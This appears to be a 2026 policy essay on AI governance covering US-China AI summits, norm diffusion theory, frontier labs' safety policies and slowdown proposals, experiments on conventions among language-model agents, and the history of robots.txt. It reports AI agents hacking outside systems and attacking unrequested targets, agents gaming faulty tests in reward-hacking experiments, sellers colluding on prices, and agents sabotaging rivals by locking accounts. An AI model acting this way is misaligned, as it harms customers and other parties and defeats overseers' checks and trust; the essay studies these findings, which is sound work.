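In Shenzhen on 19 November the leaders went slightly further. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day Trump said he would not allow strong regulation to control the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

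The clearest point came a day later from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the November 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is one side's account of a conversation, and it doesn't specify what counts as a major operation or how closely a person must be involved, so an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might satisfy it.

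Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the main disputes the leaders left unresolved. It quotes a consultant who thinks the two sides may prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new chip limits as one of several tests of a fragile détente.

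### Which argument did better?

If crises lead to agreement, incidents this small should lead to little of it, so the lack of a binding deal doesn't count against the crisis argument. The incident channel looks like a modest version of the notification rules that followed Chernobyl. But the two governments had brought AI into their talks in May, before the companies disclosed most of the incidents, and the leaders might have set up a channel without them. The argument is also hard to refute unless its supporters say beforehand how bad a crisis must be and how soon agreement should follow.

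If the veil argument is right, a country confident of its lead will refuse broad limits and the country behind will ask for them. That is roughly what happened. Bessent said Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind and that American AI companies had to keep their lead. Trump rejected strong regulation, while Xi called for cooperation. But Xi may be risking less than he appears to, because China would also refuse the inspections that a serious treaty would need.

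Both sides were willing to agree where it didn't matter who was winning. Whether a country expects to lead or to follow, it can want a warning about the other's runaway agent, or a human in charge of its missiles. These commitments also required each side to give up very little, so the explanation for the five earlier attempts fits here too. The leaders set no limits on how capable AI agents may become, how many a company may run or what they may do outside the armed forces. Apart from companies' voluntary pledges, competition in these areas remained as open as before.

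The chip controls can make a leader less willing to agree to a rule by making it more confident of winning. The state in the earlier example would barely accept the rule with a 60 percent chance of winning. If it raises that chance to 80 percent by denying its rival chips, it will refuse. Such controls might still help in the long run. Scharre and Lamberth argue that if only a few places can make the necessary hardware, fewer parties have to agree on limits later. But they warn that a country cut off from a technology may work harder to make its own. In November, Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply.

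Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs high on the agenda. Another cautious statement on AI would be consistent with both arguments. If China caught up and the United States then became willing to accept binding limits without a disaster, that would support the view that agreement is easier when neither side knows who will win. If the United States accepted them while still ahead, after an accident that hurt both countries, that would support the crisis argument.

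## How do new norms spread, and are AI norms spreading that way?

Countries and companies also adopt rules that no treaty imposes, because they come to believe that respectable countries and companies follow them. These rules are called norms. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how norms spread among states. In its life cycle, a norm emerges, then cascades from state to state, and finally becomes so familiar that nobody discusses it.

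### A third of the world, then the rest

A norm begins with norm entrepreneurs, who try to persuade governments to accept a standard that most find odd or inconvenient. The battle of Solferino in 1859 led Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, to campaign for armies to treat the wounded and their medics as neutral. He had to win over commanders who saw captured medics as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and the one Dunant helped found became the International Committee of the Red Cross.

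A norm reaches a tipping point once a critical mass of states has adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink say this rarely happens before a third of all states have done so, and that some states are critical, meaning their refusal would compromise the norm's purpose. A country that neither made nor used landmines, for example, wasn't critical to banning them. After the tipping point, governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home, because their leaders want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers and be well thought of.

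It took 82 years from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 for 20 states, about a third of the total, to give women the vote. Some 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Support for a ban on landmines spread much faster. By May 1997, 60 states, also about a third of the total, supported one. France and Britain, which both made mines, joined them in the middle of that year, and in December more than 120 states signed the Ottawa treaty. The United States had supported a ban at first but refused to sign.

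That refusal also helps explain how to recognise a norm. A state may avoid mines because it doesn't need any, so behaviour alone proves little. Finnemore and Sikkink look for excuses instead. American officials kept explaining why they needed mines in South Korea, which they would have had no reason to do if nobody thought mines were wrong.

### Norms that stall and norms that come undone

Finnemore and Sikkink built their theory mostly on norms that succeeded. They admit that many norms never tip, and mention the temperance movement against alcohol, which shared many organisers with the campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery. They also say that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. The one-third figure is less useful than it looks, because any norm that every state eventually adopts must at some point have been adopted by a third of them. To find out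 whether a third is a tipping point, researchers would have to count the norms that got that far and then stalled.

If the 20 states that had women's suffrage in 1930 were about a third of the total, only about 40 were left to adopt it, yet 48 did so over the next two decades. Some of those 48 must have been new states. A country writing its first constitution can include votes for women without overturning an existing rule, so part of the cascade may have come from new states that could adopt the norm easily.

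Norms can also decay. Crowley-Vigneau, Baykov and Wohlforth (2023) note that research has moved beyond the early models, and much of the later work is about how states contest or abandon norms. The landmine ban has become an example. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined, and cited the Russian threat.

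The norm against landmines held up for nearly three decades despite powerful holdouts, until one of them became dangerous to its neighbours. This is a bad sign for AI norms, because an AI company that ignores a norm can threaten the others every day by taking their customers. Keeping landmines also doesn't help a country displace other countries, whereas unrestrained AI agents may come to do a growing share of the world's work.

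### Publishing a policy and promising to stop

Publishing a policy on catastrophic risks is the safety norm that has spread furthest among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models (then called ARC Evals), promoted the idea in September 2023. Anthropic adopted it the same month. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set safety levels for increasingly dangerous models and committed the company to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December, and Google DeepMind its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024.

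Days later, the norm gained international backing at an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to publish policies by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies, including the three leading American developers but no Chinese company.

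Lawmakers then made parts of the norm compulsory. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice also commit to writing a safety framework. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

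Developers weakened their promises to stop even as the duty to publish became firmer. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the world could end up less safe.

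These are two norms at different stages. The norm of publishing a policy has passed the tipping point, at least in the United States and Europe, and is partway through a cascade that law now supports, but companies don't yet comply without thinking about it. The commitment to stop when a model is too dangerous had 16 signatures within a day, but two of the companies that mattered most have since made stopping depend on what their rivals do, citing a collective action problem. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, this second norm still exists, because both companies felt they had to justify loosening it.

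Adopting norms has changed some behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in its policy. But the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it had to meet so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and called the release experimental.

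The record from 2026 is worse. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI did pause training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the pause. The pause was costly, but it came after an accident, and the policies were supposed to make companies stop before one.

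### From a letter to a deadline

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI also backed the work, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without early groundwork, companies and governments will either be unable to coordinate when they need to or have to do it in much worse ways.

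Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then moved from preparing for a slowdown to asking for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face case had acted as a devoted collective, attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

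The September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

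Politicians didn't follow. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. By late October, lawmakers and the White House had come to see the AI leaders as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

Chatbot subscribers also reacted, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and the plaintiffs allege that the companies' leaders made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In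 November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu. Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary, though it leaves room for later laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", but Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

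The pact now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Amodei had meanwhile asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government might gain the power to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said developers should prove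 their safety measures before building more capable systems. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning an industry gets rules written for its own benefit.

### The case for a cascade

Much of this looks like a fast version of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle. In 2023 an open letter asked for a pause on training the largest models, and none of the leading developers paused. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous agents from models too weak to act as agents. Three years later the employees revived the idea in a milder form. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from their letter, and the heads of rival companies endorsed the idea within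 hours. All the critical American developers supported the norm before it had reached most of the smaller ones.

Amodei also describes a mechanism that resembles the desire for esteem. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. Amodei writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Finnemore and Sikkink expect professions to spread norms in much the same way, since training teaches people what to value as well as how to do the job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but sees a flaw in it. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite practices they don't care much about, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits want.

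The companies behind the four endorsements in nine hours might have reached similar views separately rather than by influencing one another, because they had all seen the same break-ins and the same acceleration. More importantly, states in the suffrage cascade changed their own laws, while these companies were mostly asking somebody else to change the law. The exception is outside evaluators, which one company committed to on 12 September and six companies called for in a pact signed 17 days later. If all six have auditors at work in the new year, that norm will have spread about as quickly as any in Finnemore and Sikkink's examples.

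### The case for conditional offers

A company may sincerely want to slow down but refuse to do so alone. Suppose two developers each choose to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 6, because the risk of disaster rises. A company that slows down alone loses its customers and gets only 2. Whether a company is better off slowing down when the other does depends on how much it would get by racing instead.

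If that is worth 8, because even a lone racer may cause a disaster, slowing down pays for a company that is confident enough in its rival. Let q be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is the better choice if

10q + 2(1 − q) ≥ 8q + 6(1 − q), or q ≥ 2/3.

In this case a convincing public promise can change what a rival does. But if racing alone is worth 12, racing is the better choice whatever the other company does, and promises have no effect. Axios describes the AI companies as being in this situation, a prisoner's dilemma. A law that fined racers 3 would restore the milder game, and slowing down would then be at least as good as racing whenever q is one half or more.

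Extra rivals make promises less useful. Suppose again that racing alone is worth 8, but that one racer among four rivals would spoil the slowdown. If each rival is 90 percent likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is 66 percent, just short of the two-thirds required.

The companies' requests fit this reading closely, because each of them does a little alone and offers to do more if everyone must.

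| Attempt in 2026 | What the parties took on themselves | What they asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nothing yet | Government help with tools for a slowdown |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Joint limits on pace, then talks with authoritarian states |
| White House Accord, September | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Possibly laws later |
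| Amodei's second essay, November | A short delay on self-improvement at Anthropic | A longer delay by law, for everyone |

The last row gives a rough measure of the difference. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of its proposed speed limit. The legal version would last 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is willing to wait about four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. OpenAI and Anthropic followed the same pattern when they weakened their safety policies, replacing promises about their own conduct with promises that depend on what others do.

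The plaintiffs in the antitrust suit target the weakest part of this arrangement by claiming, in effect, that the companies made conditional offers in public and accepted them. If courts agreed, the companies could still slow down under a law, but doing so by agreement among themselves would be legally risky. Amodei had already acknowledged this difficulty in his second step, where he noted that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

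### The case for self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and talking about a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that held everyone in place would preserve the leader's advantage. Audits and evaluators also cost a small company a larger share of its income. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want the solution left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

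Some of Anthropic's other positions would hurt its competitors. It supports tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Willison notes that Anthropic didn't sign an industry letter defending open-weight models, though the company says it has never advocated banning them.

But the November plan is an odd one for a company seeking protection. Such a company would usually want one national law that replaced stricter state laws and gave immunity to anyone who obeyed it. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei asks for a federal law that lets states set stricter rules in most areas, and says that compliance shouldn't shield companies from being sued. Letting the government block training would put the leading company most at risk, since it would usually be the first to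 reach a level that alarmed the regulator. California's law already applies only to the largest developers, so new rules needn't drive out small ones.

Mowshowitz instead objects that Anthropic makes everyone race harder by staying near the front. Anthropic does so to gain more influence over other companies' safety practices. But if those practices are still woefully inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, that influence doesn't justify intensifying the race, even if Anthropic's motive is sincere.

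A selfish motive wouldn't make the norm a bad one. DuPont had a commercial interest in replacing CFCs, and replacing them helped the ozone layer. Finnemore and Sikkink also find that many norm entrepreneurs act on a new understanding of their own interests. It matters more whether self-interest shapes the terms. Self-interest may explain why the plan is strictest about chips for China and why it calls for months of delay instead of a halt, although Amodei argues that a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

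The calls for a slowdown are best understood as conditional offers from companies that would also do well under many of the terms they propose. Self-interest alone doesn't explain why Anthropic would keep its legal liability and invite state regulators to go further, nor does a cascade explain why almost every company is waiting for the others. Outside auditing may be starting to cascade, partly because it is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down and none of the six companies has to fall behind another by accepting it.

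A company's offer to slow down if its competitors must do the same means little until someone can compel them, and in the United States only the federal government could compel all the companies at once. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but any law will still need Trump's signature unless they can find a two-thirds majority in each house.

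## How firmly do conventions hold among AI agents?

Companies could keep an agreement more easily if their agents came to treat its rules as normal and newer agents picked them up. Human societies work partly this way, since most people join the back of a queue without anyone making them. Researchers can test whether AI agents do the same by letting a group settle on a convention and then trying to break it.

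### Agreeing on a word

Most of these tests use the naming game. Two players drawn at random from a group each choose a name for something without seeing the other's choice. They gain if the names match and lose if they differ, then everyone moves on to new partners. Players know only what happened in their own recent rounds, and nobody earns anything for getting the whole group to agree. Even so, the group usually ends up with a single name. Once one name becomes slightly more common than the others, it produces more matches, and players repeat what worked.

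In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 language-model agents played the game with ten letters as the names. Agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. They remembered five rounds, and their instructions didn't mention a group. With three of the four models, the groups shared a convention by about the fifteenth round. Groups using the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed on a convention. Without interference, the conventions almost always lasted.

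Agents can agree quickly without influencing one another. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), with several models, agents matched from the first round because they all picked the first name on the list. When each agent got the list in a different order, they still agreed, but more slowly. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start.

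### How many rebels does it take?

A convention's strength depends on how many determined opponents it can withstand. The critical mass is the share of a group that must hold to a new convention before the rest switch to it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured this share in people. They paid 194 volunteers in ten online groups to agree on a name for a pictured face. Once a group had agreed, the researchers added confederates who always used a different name.

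When confederates made up 21 percent of a group or less, they failed to establish the new name, and on average only 6 percent of the other players were using it at the end. When they made up 25 percent or more, they won over most of the group every time. In one pair of groups, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

A small calculation explains why the change is so abrupt. Suppose that each ordinary player remembers the names used by their last 12 partners and picks the more common one, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Let c be the share of confederates and x the share of ordinary players who already use the new name. The chance that a random partner uses it is

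q = c + (1 − c)x.

The next value of x is the chance that the new name wins a majority among 12 such partners. If c is 20 percent and nobody else has switched, that chance is about 1 percent. Those few converts win over a few more, but x never reaches 2 percent. If c is 25 percent, x rises from 3 percent to 5 and then 7, and keeps growing until nearly everyone has switched. The threshold for c is about 24 percent, which matches the prediction of Centola and colleagues' own model for large groups. If players remember only five rounds, the threshold falls to about 17 percent.

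Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent isn't a universal figure, and that people's attachment to real customs would make those customs harder to change. The figure also measures something different from the one-third of all states in Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle, because those states had been persuaded, whereas the confederates never considered changing their minds.

Ashery and colleagues repeated the test with AI agents choosing between two letters, and the critical mass varied greatly. With most models, groups tended to prefer one letter, so the table gives the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention on each letter.

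| Model | To overturn the preferred letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the human result. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less popular letter without any pressure. These models are now old, but the 2026 benchmarking study found a similar spread. Two models switched when 20 percent of agents were committed to a new name, five needed 30 percent or more, two never switched, and two formed no convention.

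### Some conventions have the model on their side

Single agents often had no preference between the letters. In Llama 3.1 groups, for example, agents picked each letter about equally often in their first round, yet all 40 groups settled on the same one. The groups' preference came from how agents responded to particular mixtures of success and failure, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed it.

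In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a small lead gained by chance can settle the contest. If conventions among AI agents work the same way, an early start could decide which one wins. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that chance can decide the winner in small groups of agents but often not in large ones, because beyond a certain size the model's leanings decide the result. With one pair of words, one of the words won in 63 percent of runs with small groups of GPT-4o agents, and the same word won every time in large enough groups. For some models and words, chance still mattered in groups of nearly 10,000.

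Those groups started with no convention. A convention that everyone already supports may survive even if the model favors a different one, depending on what the alternative is. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, compared every pairing of eight words for emotions, using four open-weight models and a mathematical model of large groups. With a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 percent could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63 percent. For a different pair of words, the shares needed in each direction were much closer, at 21 and 29 percent.

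A convention can therefore withstand one rival and give way easily to the next. It may also fall in two steps, if the group first accepts a third convention that is easy to replace, but fewer than a tenth of the routes through one intermediate word needed less total commitment than the direct change. Model upgrades are a more ordinary threat. The thresholds depend on the model, so a secure convention may become fragile when operators switch to a new release, even if no agent has argued against it.

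Words for emotions carry no moral weight, so De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political or social. Each agent saw what all the others supported and then chose a side. Across nine models, the chance of choosing the first opinion followed the same curve:

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

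Here m is the share of agents who support the first opinion minus the share who oppose it, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own preference. An agent is undecided when m = −h, so if h is 0.2, the other opinion needs a 60 to 40 majority to cancel the agent's preference.

Suppose that β is 2 and that every agent starts with the view the model doesn't prefer. If h is 0.2, most agents keep that view because conformity outweighs preference. If h is 0.4, which means it takes a 70 to 30 majority to cancel the preference, the group drifts to the view the model prefers. The boundary between these two outcomes is at an h of about 0.27. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, a group can get stuck on the view the model doesn't prefer for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30 percent for the ChatGPT model.

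Gemma agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always came back to renewables. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues surrounded 50 agents with 225 that always supported fossil fuels. The 50 switched to fossil fuels, then returned to renewables once the 225 were gone. On another question, 35 agents that never dropped the opposing view changed the group's view permanently.

An early norm that agrees with the agents' training can therefore recover after a disturbance, while one that goes against it lasts only as long as conformity is strong enough. The agents in these experiments had no memory of earlier rounds and no task to do, so the exact boundary wouldn't carry over to agents at work, but training and conformity would probably still affect which norms last.

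### What one accepted cheat can do

A naming game has no right answer at the start, but real agents usually begin with rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how well agents follow such a rule after seeing a bad example, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task that couldn't be done honestly.

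Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

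The team's customs explain only part of the cheating. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The written rule forbade cheating but the system rewarded it, and many agents acted on the reward. A cheat in the record also gave agents working code, which may be why some copied even a cheat that had been rejected.

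Vaid then placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and none of it was labelled. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Vaid didn't randomly assign cheating neighbours, so some of the gap may come from problems that tempted a whole neighbourhood at once. But the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, as it would if cheating were spreading.

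The new habit didn't last, though. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so most of the effect disappeared with the conversation.

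Warnings worked best when they came early. When agents could see an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. That number fell to 12 when an honest teammate sent one message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second message. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. This is some of the best experimental evidence for acting early, at least on the scale of a single project.

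Training can matter more than any of this. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that in another team's experiments an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the result may not extend to every setting. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that agents pass to one another, also found large differences between models. Harmful ideas spread less easily than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune.

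### When agents want different things

In the naming game, every player wants to match the others and nobody minds which name wins, but many rules for AI agents would require some of them to give something up. The critical mass changes when one name is worth more than the other. Players with 12-round memories again gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch. If matching on the new name earned 150 points instead, the critical mass would fall from about 24 percent to 21. If it earned 300, the critical mass would fall to about 8 percent.

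Agents have some reason to resist the temptation to break a convention because they need to match others. A ban on phantom bookings gives them no such reason and depends on punishment, so it can fail even if no minority reaches a critical mass. Ye and Zino (2024) draw the same distinction for people in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*. Conventions can survive because everyone benefits from doing the same thing, whereas groups often enforce norms by punishing those who break them.

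Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how Claude agents behaved when their interests clashed. In a pricing game, three to eight sellers each tried to maximize their own profit and could win customers by undercutting the others. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched prices to the penny without one by watching a public list. So agents can keep to a convention that each has an incentive to break, though this one harmed customers.

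The agents may have coordinated because they think so much alike. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave the same name to their branch of a software project. But similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same moment and their scores all collapsed, so a norm among copies of one model could collapse just as suddenly.

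A harder test gave three agents the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Every model Anthropic tested began to sabotage its rivals, for example by locking their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Some Mythos 5 agents held a speed contest to choose the language, and the losers conceded. The winner had looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured its own language.

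Anthropic points out that these agents have no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to and no colleague who remembers what they did. Human norms rely on all of these.

### Compared with people

People can keep even a harmful norm going for centuries. China's Manchu government tried to end footbinding from 1665, yet most women in the northern countryside still had bound feet at the start of the twentieth century. The practice then disappeared within about 30 years. Ye and Zino see this pattern of long persistence and sudden change in many norms. The pattern depends on each generation teaching the next what the neighbours will think.

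Agents aren't yet good at that kind of learning. *Reading the Room* (2026) placed newcomer agents in communities with very simple norms, such as using a smiley face, and found that the newcomers varied widely in how well they learned the norms, even when they ran on a frontier-level model. Conventions with determined opponents also become less secure over time. In a simulation in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026), a committed minority that moved around the network nearly always won in the end, and longer memories mainly slowed it down. The simulated agents followed simple rules and were not language models, but AI agents that complete thousands of rounds a day would give such a minority plenty of time.

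The norms that agents develop among themselves are probably less durable than human ones, even though some models resist a committed minority better than people do. These norms exist largely in conversations and shared records, which end, and operators replace the underlying models. Bad habits that start early should therefore be easier to clear away too, unless selection or training on the agents' own work builds them into later versions.

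Behavior that developers train into a model can hold much more firmly against other agents, as Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest reports suggest. But it lasts only as long as developers keep training for it, and one company can change it in every copy with its next release. An early agreement would last longer if it bound the companies that train the models and the operators who decide which work to accept than if it relied on agents to pass on good customs.

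## What became of rules made for earlier software agents?

Operators have had to agree on rules for software agents before, though those agents were much simpler. The people who ran the first web crawlers agreed on a rule while one web page could still list every known crawler. On the Ethereum blockchain, trading bots were already in costly bidding wars by the time anyone offered a better way to compete.

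### A rule that nobody enforced

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages by following links. In 1993 and 1994, some crawlers flooded websites with requests or triggered scripts they should have left alone, such as online votes. Martijn Koster, of the British company Nexor, proposed a rule to address this in February 1994. In a mailing-list message headed *Important* (Koster, 1994), he discouraged debate about whether crawlers were good or bad, and wrote that the major crawler developers already favoured his proposal. By early July, according to his follow-up message *ANNOUNCE* (Koster, 1994), most working crawlers followed the rule or soon would.

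The rule is a text file called robots.txt, which a website keeps at a fixed address. It might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

In the first two lines, the site's owner asks crawlers in general to stay out of the drafts folder, and in the last two, asks ExampleBot to stay away from the whole site. A crawler that follows the rule reads this file first. It looks for a group of lines under its own name and uses the group with the asterisk if it finds none.

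The file cannot stop a crawler. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (The Web Robots Pages, 1994), the text that crawler authors agreed on, states that nobody enforces it and that future robots may not use it. Koster (1995) wrote in *Robots in the Web* that crawler authors complied anyway because the rule was very simple to implement and public pressure was considerable. His list of active robots added to the pressure, because web users could look up whose robot had misbehaved.

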